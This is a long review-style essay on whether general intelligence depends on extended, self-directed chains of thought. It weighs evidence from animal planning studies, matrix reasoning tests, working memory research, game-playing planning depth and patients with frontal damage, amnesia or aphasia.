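Planning looks more like reasoning. In a 2006 study, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught orangutans and bonobos to use a particular tool to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, let the apes choose from four objects, sent them out of the room and let them return an hour or a night later. The apes chose the useful tool more often than chance would predict. In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported similar results for ravens. The birds picked out a stone that worked an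 apparatus, or a bottle cap that they could trade with a person for food, up to 17 hours before they could use it. They tended to choose these objects over a smaller, immediate reward. Lund University, where Osvath works, described their self-control as similar to that of great apes.

*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) simulated both experiments with a program that cannot simulate future events. The program stores a value for each action in each situation, and a separate value for each object or situation. During training, handing over a bottle cap brings food, so the cap becomes valuable, just as the sound of a clicker becomes rewarding to a rabbit that has often heard it before being fed. The program then picks the cap because of this stored value, not because it predicts a later trade. It reproduced the main patterns in both studies, including the ravens' preference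 for useful objects over a small reward. A simpler version that could not store the value of objects failed to do so.

Lind's simulations show only that the experiments cannot rule out that ravens learn this way. Osvath and Kabadayi answered earlier critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (2018). According to Lind, they defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal cannot sense, in a domain for which it has no inborn predisposition. He points out that his program meets this definition, so the dispute is partly about what counts as planning.

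A preference for one object cannot explain every result. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), three of four crows chose different tools depending on which apparatus they had seen an experimenter set up, but only four of the nine crows had passed the initial training. In the wild, male orangutans give long calls that indicate their direction of travel about a day in advance, according to *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction*.

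Even if all these animals plan as people do, their plans span many hours but involve few steps. A raven that takes a bottle cap, waits 17 hours and hands it over has connected two or three steps, so its success is not evidence of extended thought. An animal's failure would not be good evidence that it lacks the capacity either. Martin-Ordas (2020), in *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, gave young children and adults a problem that required two tools, and even the adults struggled to select both before they started using one.

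Animals can also carry out long sequences of actions without planning them. Lind and Jon-And describe a chimpanzee that picks up a nut, places it on an anvil, picks up a stone, strikes the nut and eats the kernel. Each action changes what the chimpanzee sees, which prompts the next one. Young chimpanzees take nearly four years to learn to put the actions together. Longer sequences quickly become impossible to find by blind trial and error, because an animal with ten possible actions has ten billion possible sequences of ten. A mind that could work out in advance which sequences made sense would avoid most of that search, which is a reason to expect extended thought to be useful. But Lind and Jon-And mention other ways to reduce the search, including inborn tendencies, learning from others and culture.

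### Language and culture

Most people who can make bread, treat an infection or add fractions learned how from someone else instead of working it out themselves. On one view, learning from others is the main reason humans can do so much more than other apes, and an individual's ability to reason at length matters much less.

Ghirlanda and colleagues accept that people may succeed in the sequence experiments by putting a rule into words, such as "respond only when blue comes before yellow". But they observe that language itself depends on order, as the difference in meaning between "killer whale" and "whale killer" shows, and they suggest that language and memory for order may help each other develop in childhood. Reindl and colleagues emphasise that children grow up surrounded by sequences and practise them constantly. No experiment has yet separated these influences, so the difference between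 humans and other apes cannot show which of them human intelligence depends on.

The cultural view weakens the argument from human abilities but doesn't refute it. Somebody had to make each discovery before anyone else could learn it, and some discoveries plausibly took long trains of thought. Many people may have built up other discoveries by each adding a step or two, without any one of them following the whole chain.

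### Infants

Babies learn to recognise people, handle objects, move around and understand words, though nobody has observed one working through a long argument. They are already sensitive to patterns in time. Watanabe and Tsuji describe a study in which Gary Marcus and colleagues found that seven-month-olds who had listened to syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga" recognised the same pattern in new syllables. But recognising a three-syllable pattern is very different from reasoning in many steps.

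Whether infants are a counterexample depends on the definition of general intelligence. They do not yet have it if it means matching the abilities of a well-educated adult, but they have a much better claim if it means learning new skills efficiently, as François Chollet proposed. The premise concerns what a mind can do now, and a baby cannot follow a proof however hard it tries. It is therefore a weak defense of the premise to say that nearly all infants will be able to think at length when they are older. A better defense is that infants learn a broad range of things but cannot yet solve a broad range of problems. They are good evidence that broad learning does not require extended thought, but much weaker evidence that general intelligence does not require it.

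### Findings that would matter

Several human abilities might be part of the capacity for extended thought, or depend on it. For each, some findings would support the premise, at least for humans, and others would count against it.

| Human ability | Would support the premise | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the order of events | People who lose this ability also lose the ability to deal with new kinds of problem | People who lose it still deal with new problems as well as before |
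| Holding intermediate results in working memory | People who can hold only one or two results fail at most unfamiliar tasks | Such people do well at a wide range of unfamiliar tasks without notes |
| Solving long problems unaided | Skill at long problems predicts success at many other tasks, even among people with similar schooling | Some people fail only when a problem has many dependent steps, and do well at everything else |
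| Keeping one's own thinking on course | People who need constant prompting cannot cope with new situations alone | People who lose track of long thoughts still cope with new situations alone |
| Learning broadly in childhood | Children can solve a much wider range of problems once they can reason in many steps | Children become as versatile as adults before they can reason in many steps |

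## Step-by-step reasoning and measured intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Most of the tests that best measure this general ability don't involve many steps of reasoning, though one would expect them to if the ability depended on carrying reasoning that far.

The best measures are tests of fluid intelligence, which use unfamiliar problems. *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* (2017) cites an analysis of 450 sets of test results by the psychologist John Carroll, who found that two kinds of task work especially well: discovering a rule from examples and working out what follows from given statements. In *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations*, Chuderski (2022) adds that fluid intelligence is more closely related than any other ability to the general factor behind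 all mental tests. In some studies, the two are statistically indistinguishable.

### What a matrix problem requires

The most widely used test of fluid intelligence is probably Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each problem shows a three-by-three grid of geometric patterns with the bottom-right one missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing pattern from several options. About 90% of people solve the easiest problems and about 10% solve the hardest.

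Here is an invented problem of the same kind. Every row contains a circle, a square and a triangle. The number of lines under the shape rises from one to three across each row. There are also dots in some corners, and the third cell of a row has a dot only where exactly one of the first two cells has one. The bottom row starts with a triangle that has one line and dots in the top-left and top-right corners. Next comes a circle with two lines and dots in the top-right and bottom-left corners. The missing cell follows from three separate pieces of reasoning:

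- The row already has a triangle and a circle, so the missing shape is a square.
- The first two cells have one line and two lines, so the missing cell has three.
- Both cells have a top-right dot, so that dot disappears. The top-left and bottom-left dots each appear once, so they stay.

For each of the three features, the solver must spot a pattern in the first row, check it against the second and apply it to the third. That makes nine steps, plus one to put the answer together. But the features are independent, so three people could work on them at the same time, and the longest chain has only about four steps. This count is rough, because a real solver may try several wrong rules and each failure may suggest what to try next, but the chain is still much shorter than in a proof that takes an afternoon.

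People may not need to do all of this for the test to measure their intelligence. Chuderski reviews three experiments in which researchers taught people the rules of Raven's test before they took it. If the test worked because people had to discover the rules, this training should have made it a worse measure. The researchers used working memory capacity as a stand-in for general ability. Scores became more closely related to it in two of the experiments, and the relationship stayed about the same in the third. Chuderski argues that a task can measure fluid intelligence well even if people only have to represent one fairly simple relation correctly. If he is right, these tests distinguish between people mainly by how well they can take a single step.

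### Working memory

Working memory may limit reasoning, because a person who cannot keep intermediate results in mind will have trouble using them. Psychologists often measure it by asking people to check a series of equations and then recall the solutions in order. According to Chuderski, working memory capacity is the strongest known predictor of intelligence and explains between half and three-quarters of the differences between people.

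Researchers disagree about how closely working memory and fluid intelligence are related. Chuderski describes a fairly large study that found a correlation of .94 between them, which fell to .74 when the researchers accounted for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age. The proportion of variation that the two measures share, which is the square of the correlation, fell from 88% to 55%.

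Time limits matter even more. In another study that Chuderski cites, working memory and performance on two intelligence tests shared 100% of their variation when time was very short, but only 36% when people had almost as long as they wanted. People in a hurry rarely reach the hardest problems, and they have little time to check their answers or look for counterexamples. The highest figures therefore come from the conditions that leave the least room for extended thought. When people have more time, factors other than working memory matter more. These might include the ability to reason for longer, though neither study tested this.

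The direction of causation is also unclear. Chuderski points out that checking equations while remembering their solutions is about as complicated as some reasoning tests. Intelligence might therefore lead to good scores on the memory tests, rather than good memory leading to intelligence, or both might depend on many of the same features of the brain.

A small working memory does not limit the length of a train of thought in any simple way. A person who can add up a long column of figures may still fail at a single step that requires comparing five things at once. Research on working memory is therefore mostly evidence about how much people can handle at one time, not how many steps they can take.

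### Dividing a problem into parts

Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues (2017), in *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence*, proposed that fluid intelligence depends mainly on splitting a complicated problem into simple parts and attending to each part separately. They tested this with matrix problems that had three features, shown either together in a single two-by-two grid or each in its own grid. Participants drew the answer instead of choosing it from a list, so they could finish one feature and forget it before starting the next. In one experiment, participants also had no time limit.

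Adults with low fluid intelligence still did badly on the whole problems, but dividing the problems for them eliminated most of their mistakes. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, where the researchers worked, reports in its summary *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017) that scores on the new test correlated strongly with scores on the Cattell Culture Fair, a traditional test of fluid intelligence. In a later summary, *A core cognitive operation in problem solving and intelligence* (2021), the unit concludes that standard tests measure the ability to organise a problem into easily solved parts.

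*Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10 at four Irish primary schools. Each child tried ten whole problems and ten divided ones. On average, the children drew 56% of the features correctly on the whole problems and 89% on the divided ones. This is a very large effect. The layout accounted for 77% of the variation that nothing else in the analysis explained (partial eta squared = .77).

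The length of the reasoning cannot explain this difference. The children had to work out the same number of features in both versions, and the features did not depend on one another in either. The total time was also about the same. With whole problems, the children looked for about 11 seconds before they started to draw and then drew for 18. With divided problems, they looked for about 7 seconds and drew for 24.

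However, the children's results do not fit Duncan's theory perfectly. If fluid intelligence were mainly the ability to divide problems, it should matter much less once somebody else has divided them. But scores on a fluid reasoning test explained almost as much of the variation in the children's results on divided problems (14%) as on whole ones (16%). Children with low scores gained no more from the divided layout than those with high scores, whereas low-scoring adults had gained the most. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that nearly all children of this age may have trouble dividing problems, much like low-scoring adults. That would explain why they all gained about equally, but not why the high scorers still did better after the problems had been divided. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that the two layouts may have made different demands on working memory.

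Both experiments are better evidence about self-direction than about length. In the divided version, the experimenter decides what the child should look at, much as a tutor decides what a pupil should ask next. The children do not seem to have learned to make this choice themselves. Those who did the divided problems first were no better at the whole ones afterwards, even though the experimenters had shown everyone how to work through one feature at a time. But choosing which of three shapes to look at takes far less self-direction than keeping a proof on course for hours.

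Another experiment suggests that the difficulty comes from organising a task, even if each part is easy. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017) gave people a task with several independent rules, only one of which applied at any moment. Adding rules still made people with lower fluid intelligence perform worse.

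A long argument also has many parts, and someone who loses track of a few separate rules would probably struggle with a proof that relies on thirty earlier results. *Integrated intelligence from distributed brain activity* (Duncan, Assem and Shashidhara, 2020) describes fluid intelligence as a process of focusing on the parts of a task and organising them into the structure it requires. That is a plausible reason to expect intelligence and extended thought to go together, but it is an extrapolation, because people in these experiments worked on problems that took seconds.

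### Getting the answer right at once

According to a common view, people's first answers come from unreliable intuition, and intelligent people do better because they stop to think and correct themselves. If this were true, intelligence would depend on at least a second step of reasoning. Psychologists test this view by asking people to answer immediately, often while keeping something else in memory, and then letting them answer again with as much time as they like.

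A typical problem describes a room with 995 engineers and five lawyers. Someone picked at random from the room loves arguing about politics. Is this person more likely to be an engineer or a lawyer? The description suggests a lawyer, but there are so many more engineers that "engineer" is the better answer.

*The smart intuitor* (Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, 2020) found that cognitive ability predicted correct first answers to such problems better than it predicted the correction of wrong ones. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, since people who are usually right at first have few chances to correct a mistake.

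Familiarity is another possible explanation. Many people learned about probability at school, and with enough practice they may apply its rules without effort. Matrix problems are a better test because people have less relevant knowledge. Charbit, Boissin and De Neys (2024), in *Sound Intuiting in Intelligence Tests*, gave 100 people problems similar to Raven's. They classified 12% as intuitors, who consistently got the answer right at once, and 38% as deliberators, who needed time to think. The other 50% were inaccurate even with unlimited time. About a quarter of those who could do the problems therefore did not need to deliberate.

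*Intuition and Deliberation in Fluid Intelligence Tests*, a preprint of two studies with the same method, gives a similar figure of more than 20%. But most of the correct final answers came from people who first answered incorrectly and then corrected themselves. So people can solve a matrix problem by intuition alone, but they more often solve one by deliberating.

There is also evidence that intelligent people deliberate differently. Some people judge an argument by looking for a counterexample, a situation where the premises are true but the conclusion is false, while others estimate how likely the conclusion is. *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoners?* (2024) reports that the first group scored 0.44 on a combined scale of IQ and reflective thinking, and the second scored −0.10. Looking for a counterexample is a way of checking one's own reasoning, which is part of self-direction.

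All of these problems are short, whether people solve them by intuition or by deliberation. Someone who sees immediately that the person is probably an engineer has skipped one or two steps, which is no reason to think anybody could skip the steps of a long proof. The results count against the idea that intelligence is always deliberate, but the premise does not imply that it is.

### Spending longer on hard problems

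If intelligence involves long reasoning, we might expect intelligent people to spend longer on hard problems. *Response to Difficulty Drives Variation in IQ Test Performance* (2024) reports that people who did well on Raven's problems tended to slow down as the problems became harder, while people who got the later problems wrong did not spend much more time on them than on the early ones.

*An IRT–Multiple Indicators Multiple Causes (MIMIC) Approach* (2018) found that people who took longer on easy questions had lower ability and were more likely to be wrong, while those who took longer on difficult questions were more likely to be right.

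One model of response times explains the reversal without assuming that intelligent people are generally slow. *Faster ≠ Smarter* (2023) describes the idea behind it, which is that people spend longest on problems that match their ability. Leaving out differences in people's general speed, differences between problems and random variation, the formula is:

ln t = μ − γ|θ − b|

Here t is the time a person spends, θ is the person's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, μ sets the average time, and γ determines how quickly time falls as the gap between ability and difficulty grows. Suppose γ is 0.5 and people spend 60 seconds on a problem that matches their ability. If Ann's ability is 2 and Bob's is 0, Bob takes 60 seconds on a problem of difficulty 0 and Ann takes 22. On a problem of difficulty 2, Ann takes 60 seconds and Bob takes 22, perhaps because he sees no way to make progress and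 guesses.

So it is hard to tell whether intelligent people succeed because they persist, or persist because they can see that they are making progress. Persistence alone is not enough, since *Faster ≠ Smarter* reports that children with higher ability also took longer to give *wrong* answers.

The pattern does not hold for every test. *The Role of Response Times on the Measurement of Mental Ability* (2022) reports that people of lower ability spent longer than others on difficult verbal questions and still did worse. *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect* (2023) notes that more able people tend to be faster on some complex tasks and slower on others.

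Even a perfectly consistent relationship would be weak evidence about extended thought, because time spent on a problem does not measure how many reasoning steps build on one another. A person who spends five minutes on a matrix problem may be building a long argument or trying twenty unrelated ideas that each take one step.

### How far ahead people plan

Games are a better place to look for dependent steps, because each move a player imagines changes which moves are possible next. Many laboratory tests of planning are too simple to help much here. The popular Two-Step Task, for example, requires people to think only two steps ahead, as *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out.

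Psychologists have studied planning in chess since Adriaan de Groot's work in the 1940s. They have long disagreed about whether experts win because they look further ahead or because they recognise more patterns on the board. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and the first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but the game has about 10^16 possible positions, so nobody can memorise the right moves.

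Nobody can directly observe how far ahead a person is thinking, so Van Opheusden and colleagues wrote a program that plays like a person, oversights included, and adjusted it to match each player's moves. The program estimates how good a position is from simple features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap. It then follows the most promising sequence of moves, re-evaluates it, and switches to another if that looks better. Planning depth is the length of the best sequence it has found, counting both players' moves. The researchers also recorded the eye movements of ten players, and the program searched many of the same squares that those players looked at.

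The program matched people best with a planning depth of four to six moves. This estimate may be too high. Players said they looked fewer moves ahead, and earlier studies of other tasks found lower numbers. The program also tends to keep searching after its decision is settled, and when the researchers made it stop earlier, the estimates fell. Van Opheusden and colleagues add that people probably plan only the first few moves in detail.

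Planning depth increased with practice. Thirty people played over five sessions, and by the last they were planning about one move deeper than in the first. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. An estimated 36 of those points came from deeper planning and 46 from fewer oversights. Depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version who had each played at least 100 games.

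However, planning further ahead does not always help, because a train of thought also depends on the quality of its individual steps. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they planned further ahead but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more features of the board.

The results also weaken the contrast between planning and pattern recognition. Stronger players were better at remembering the features that matter in the game, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that this lets them evaluate positions faster and so search further. In their commentary *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) treat the study as a contribution to the old debate, not the end of it. The study is also about expertise in one game. The players who planned furthest were not necessarily the most intelligent, and practice made the same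 people plan further ahead.

Planning depth measures the length of the sequence of moves that a player imagines, not the number of thoughts it takes to find it. In the program, each choice of what to examine next depends on the results so far, so finding a sequence of five moves can take many more than five dependent steps. A whole game is not one continuous train of thought, because each reply from the opponent gives the player a new position to think about.

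### Short tests and long achievements

A child spends less than a minute on each problem in a test like the ones above, yet O'Brien and colleagues report that early fluid reasoning predicts later success at school, employment and health. Some of these outcomes take years to achieve. If short problems can predict them, long reasoning may seem to add little.

A short test may predict achievements that take much longer, but this doesn't show that those achievements are possible without long reasoning. A doctor can measure someone's blood pressure in a minute and use the result to estimate the risk of a heart attack ten years later, even though heart disease takes far longer than a minute to develop. The test and the achievements may both depend on something else, such as organising the parts of a task well. In that case, the people who score highly may also be the ones who can reason for longest,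 and the test would predict their success even if long reasoning produced it.

Most achievements that take a long time may not require long trains of thought. Someone can earn a degree by solving thousands of short problems, with help from teachers and notes, and stay employed through reliability and good judgement. If so, tests would predict achievement because it consists of tasks much like those on the test.

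To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give people unfamiliar problems with, say, 5, 50 and 200 equally easy steps, each depending on earlier ones. If performance on the longest problems predicted later achievement much better than performance on the shortest did, that would be good evidence that the ability to sustain a train of thought matters in its own right. None of the experiments above included problems nearly that long.

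## People whose sustained thought is impaired or unusual

If long trains of thought matter in their own right, people who can no longer sustain one should have lost much of their general intelligence. Some people with brain damage score well on intelligence tests but cannot organise half an hour of shopping, others forget almost everything once their attention moves on, and others have lost most of their language. These people are the closest human cases to general intelligence without extended, self-directed thought, though all of them kept some capacity for such thought.

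### Frontal damage

At 35, the patient known as EVR was a prudent man with a good professional record. Surgery to remove a brain tumour then damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on both sides (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). *Severe disturbance of higher cognition after bilateral frontal lobe ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) reports that he went on to lose his savings in a business venture with a disreputable partner, drift through several jobs and divorce twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating plans and driving past to see how busy each place was, and still not decide. Yet he scored well above average on a standard IQ test.

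EVR thought about restaurants for far longer than most people do, so it would be misleading to describe him as an intelligent man who couldn't think things through. In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him problems about social situations and asked him to list possible responses, predict their consequences and plan the steps towards a goal. He did at least as well as healthy people. So he could still follow a train of thought when an examiner set the problem, but in daily life he had trouble with one part of self-direction, deciding when to stop.

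#### The errands test

Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, tried to measure this sort of failure in three people whose head injuries involved the front of the brain. All three scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two also did well on various tests designed to detect frontal damage. But in such tests the examiner usually says what to do and when to start. According to Antoniak, Clores and colleagues (2019), in *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, people taking them rarely have to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes.

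Shallice and Burgess therefore devised two longer tests. In the Six Elements Test, people had 15 minutes to divide between six simple tasks. They could switch whenever they liked, subject to a few rules about order and timing. The Multiple Errands Test took place in a London shopping street. The patients had to buy things such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, be at a certain place at a certain time, and collect information to write on a postcard. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible. Observers recorded an error when a patient did something inefficiently, broke a rule, misunderstood a task or failed to complete one.

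All three patients had severe difficulties with both tests, and they typically spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but could not recall it later unless something in front of them reminded them. On this account, a patient who means to buy bread may remember to do so when passing a bakery, but may miss a meeting because nothing in the street is a reminder of it.

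Three patients are very few, and the original study compared them with only nine healthy people on the errands. Tranel and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, repeated both tests with larger groups, using a shopping mall in Iowa for the errands. The average results were:

| Group | People | Tasks attempted in the Six Elements Test | Errors in the errands test |
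|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | 9 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 8 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Damage elsewhere in the brain | 17 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| No brain damage | 20 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

Patients with ventromedial damage made more than twice as many errors on the errands as healthy people. The differences on the Six Elements Test were small enough to be due to chance. Among the patients, IQ was not significantly related to performance on either test. *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* similarly reports that patients with neurological conditions did worse than healthy people even after the researchers adjusted for IQ.

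These scores show that the ability was reduced but not absent. The patients with ventromedial damage completed some of their errands, and healthy people made mistakes too. Tranel and colleagues doubted that either test was useful for diagnosing individuals, because the group differences were not dramatic.

Few of the errands depend on one another, either. A patient can buy the loaf before or after the pastilles, and several people could split the list and finish it sooner. The hard part is keeping track of the whole list without prompting. The patients' failures are therefore evidence that someone can lose much of their self-direction and still do well on an intelligence test, but they provide very little evidence about whether the same people could follow a long proof.

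#### Whether intelligence survives

John Duncan argued that the intelligence of patients with normal IQs after frontal damage is less intact than it looks. According to *Binet's Error*, his explanation is that the damage affects fluid intelligence but not acquired knowledge. Standard IQ tests include vocabulary and general knowledge, which people mostly acquired before their injury. In *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (1995), Duncan and two colleagues described three frontal patients who had high scores on a standard IQ test but scored more than 20 points lower on the Culture Fair test, which uses unfamiliar visual problems.

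Duncan also designed a task to produce what he called goal neglect. People watch pairs of letters and digits appear in quick succession. They must report only the letters on one side, ignore the digits and change sides when they see a certain cue. Some people disregard one of these instructions even though they understand it and can repeat it. Duncan found this in patients with frontal lobe damage and also in healthy people with low fluid intelligence, which suggests that fluid intelligence and at least one part of self-direction are closely connected.

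Later comparisons mostly support Duncan, though they found only modest losses. In *Strategy and suppression impairments after right lateral prefrontal and orbito-frontal lesions*, 25 frontal patients had a median score of 7 on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, while 28 healthy people had a median of 10. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that patients scored 0.46 standard deviations lower than healthy people on a test of fluid intelligence. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of healthy people would do better than the average patient. In *Effect of frontal lobe lesions on the recollection and familiarity components*, 24 frontal patients averaged 11.63 on Raven's matrices and healthy people averaged 12.82. That difference was not significant, but a study of that size can easily miss a modest difference.

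*Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) reports that patients with brain damage divided their time among tasks significantly less evenly than healthy people, even after the researchers allowed for differences in IQ. If a loss of fluid intelligence explained such patients' trouble with errands, they would fit the premise well, because they would have lost both abilities together. The study compared 30 healthy people with 32 patients who had damage in various parts of the brain, 14 of them only in the frontal lobes. The patients' average IQ on the Culture Fair test was 96, and the healthy people's was 107. In one task, participants had nine minutes to try three hotel jobs, such as sorting bills by customer, and had to divide the time as evenly as they could. Their score was the total number of seconds by which they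 missed the ideal of three minutes per job, so someone who spent all nine minutes on the bills would score 720 (360 for the bills and 180 for each neglected job). The patients averaged 335 and the healthy people 158.

Duncan was one of the researchers on this study, which qualifies his earlier argument. Frontal damage can lower fluid intelligence, but that loss does not explain all the difficulty patients have with open-ended tasks, or every failure on ordinary tests of frontal function. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* describes several groups of patients whose deficits in card sorting and verbal fluency disappeared once researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. In the study of frontal patients' memory, however, the difference in verbal fluency remained.

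Smith and colleagues also tried to isolate the difficulty of breaking away from an activity. Participants judged either pictures or words, and a subtle cue showed which to judge. Healthy people switched tasks as quickly after twelve trials of the same task as after four. Patients took about two-thirds of a second longer to switch after twelve trials than after four, as if they had become stuck in the task.

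But patients who did badly at this were not usually the ones who divided their time badly in the hotel task, and the worst performers had damage in widely scattered places. Smith and colleagues concluded that open-ended tasks may be sensitive to brain damage simply because they combine many processes, any of which can go wrong. If they are right, "self-direction" may not be a single ability that an injury could remove on its own. A patient who had lost all of it might also have lost much of their general intelligence, but none of these patients had.

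### Amnesia

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, long known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterward H.M. could not form lasting memories of what happened to him. *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (1957), by Scoville and Brenda Milner, describes the case. H.M. scored 104 on an IQ test before the operation and 112 after it. He could hold a conversation and repeat a short list of digits, but once something distracted him, he forgot what he had just been doing.

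Milner once asked H.M. to remember the number 584, and he could still give it 15 minutes later. He explained that the digits add up to 17, so he only had to remember 8. Taking 8 from 17 leaves 9, which splits into 5 and 4, and those go on either side of the 8. Soon after his attention moved elsewhere, he forgot the number, the method and that he had been asked to remember anything.

H.M. had invented a chain of dependent steps and kept it going without help, so he had clearly not lost all self-direction. The chain was short, since he was repeating the same few steps, but amnesia of this kind doesn't in itself limit the number of steps. H.M. could presumably have added up a long column of figures, keeping only the latest total in mind, as long as nobody interrupted him. He would have struggled with a proof that relied on a result from an hour earlier, because he couldn't have kept that result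 in his head. He was fond of crosswords, where he didn't have to remember earlier answers because they stayed on the page.

The British musician Clive Wearing lost his memory to a brain infection in 1985, and he forgets each experience within seconds. His diary consists largely of entries in which he writes that he has just woken up for the first time, most of which he later crossed out because he didn't believe he had written them. He can still play the piano, and after his illness he could conduct his old choir. Playing a long piece of music is not much like following an argument, though, because the score or a practised skill supplies each next step. Wearing's intelligence scores were about average. His illness also damaged his knowledge of words and facts, so he is a less clear case than H.M.

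Both men could reason within a short span but could not retain the results beyond it. Whether they were still generally intelligent depends on the definition. H.M. scored higher than most people on an IQ test, but each question on such a test takes only a minute or two, so having thoughts that lasted only a few minutes put him at little disadvantage. If general intelligence means the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, he had lost much of it. He learned very few new facts and could not live alone, although he did learn to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, improving over several days without remembering that he had practised.

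Memory loss would have deprived H.M. of long thoughts and much of his ability to cope with new situations even if neither depended on the other. So although a defender of the premise could say that it predicts losing both together, his case doesn't show that the premise is true. A person who forgets where the kitchen is will struggle in a new house however well they can reason. Amnesia may also do more than stop people from storing results. In 2007, Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five people with damage to the hippocampus, part of the temporal lobe, to imagine new scenes, such as lying on a beach. Four produced only fragmentary descriptions.

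### Thinking without language

Long reasoning usually seems to happen in words, on paper or in the head, so people who lose language might also lose extended thought. Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, usually a stroke. Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia in *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005). The men could not use grammar to work out who did what to whom, so they had trouble telling "the man killed the lion" from "the lion killed the man".

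In arithmetic, however, the men handled order and structure well. They could tell 12 − 5 from 5 − 12, where the order of the numbers matters much as the order of the nouns does in the sentence. They could also solve problems with brackets, such as 50 − ((4 + 7) × 4), which requires finding 11, then 44, then 6, because each step after the first uses the previous result. One of the men had earlier shown that he could work out causes and predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do.

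Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson built a broader case on such patients in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024). They added evidence from brain scans that the areas that respond strongly when people read or listen to sentences respond little or not at all when the same people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what a computer program does. They also pointed out that some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently, so having language is not enough for good reasoning either.

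The patients had used language for decades before their strokes, and it may have helped them learn the methods they still used. Varley's results therefore do not show that a child who never had language could learn to reason this way. The problems were also short. A three-step chain of reasoning is much shorter than a proof that takes an afternoon, and no experiment has established how long a chain people with severe aphasia can follow without words. Fedorenko has described some who still play chess, which takes more steps, but they can see the position on the board rather than having to remember it.

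Healthy people also differ in how much they silently talk to themselves. *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), by Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan, compared nearly a hundred people who had reported either very little inner speech or a great deal on a questionnaire. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. The groups did about equally well at switching between tasks, a skill closer to self-direction than the other two.

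The weaker memory for words could make a long argument harder to follow, since people often keep an intermediate result in mind by repeating it. But some participants compensated for having little inner speech by talking aloud, and among those who did, the difference in performance disappeared. These findings depend on people describing their own minds accurately, which they may not do. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt uses a beeper to interrupt people at random moments and asks what they were experiencing just before it sounded. Many are surprised by their answers. In his samples, inner speech was present only about a quarter of the time on average, and some people had almost none.

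These findings are evidence that a train of thought doesn't have to consist of words, but not that general intelligence is possible without trains of thought. The men with aphasia still had to find 11 before they could find 44, and they carried out these steps in some medium other than words. A much better counterexample would be a person who could solve an equally complicated but unfamiliar problem without any intermediate steps, and nobody has reported such a person.

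### How much people control their thinking

Healthy people's minds also wander, perhaps much more than they think. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments what they were doing and whether they were thinking about something else. In *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010), they reported that people's minds were wandering in 46.9% of the samples. The figure was at least 30% for every activity except making love.

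The survey recorded whether people were thinking about their current activity, not whether they controlled their thoughts. A mathematician who worked on a proof while washing up would have counted as mind-wandering. Paul Seli and colleagues have since found that people often let their minds wander on purpose. The survey is therefore good evidence that people frequently think about something other than what they are doing, but a poor measure of how often they lose control of their thoughts. Even if generally intelligent people spend nearly half their waking lives mind-wandering, general intelligence may still require considerable self-direction.

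The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger makes a stronger claim in *The Myth of Cognitive Agency* (2013), that most conscious thought happens automatically, like breathing, rather than as a deliberate action. He counts people as mentally autonomous only when they can control their own thinking, which includes being able to stop it. People who haven't noticed their mind wandering can't stop it, because they don't know it is happening. Counting both mind-wandering and dreams, Metzinger estimates that people lack this autonomy for about two-thirds of their conscious lives.

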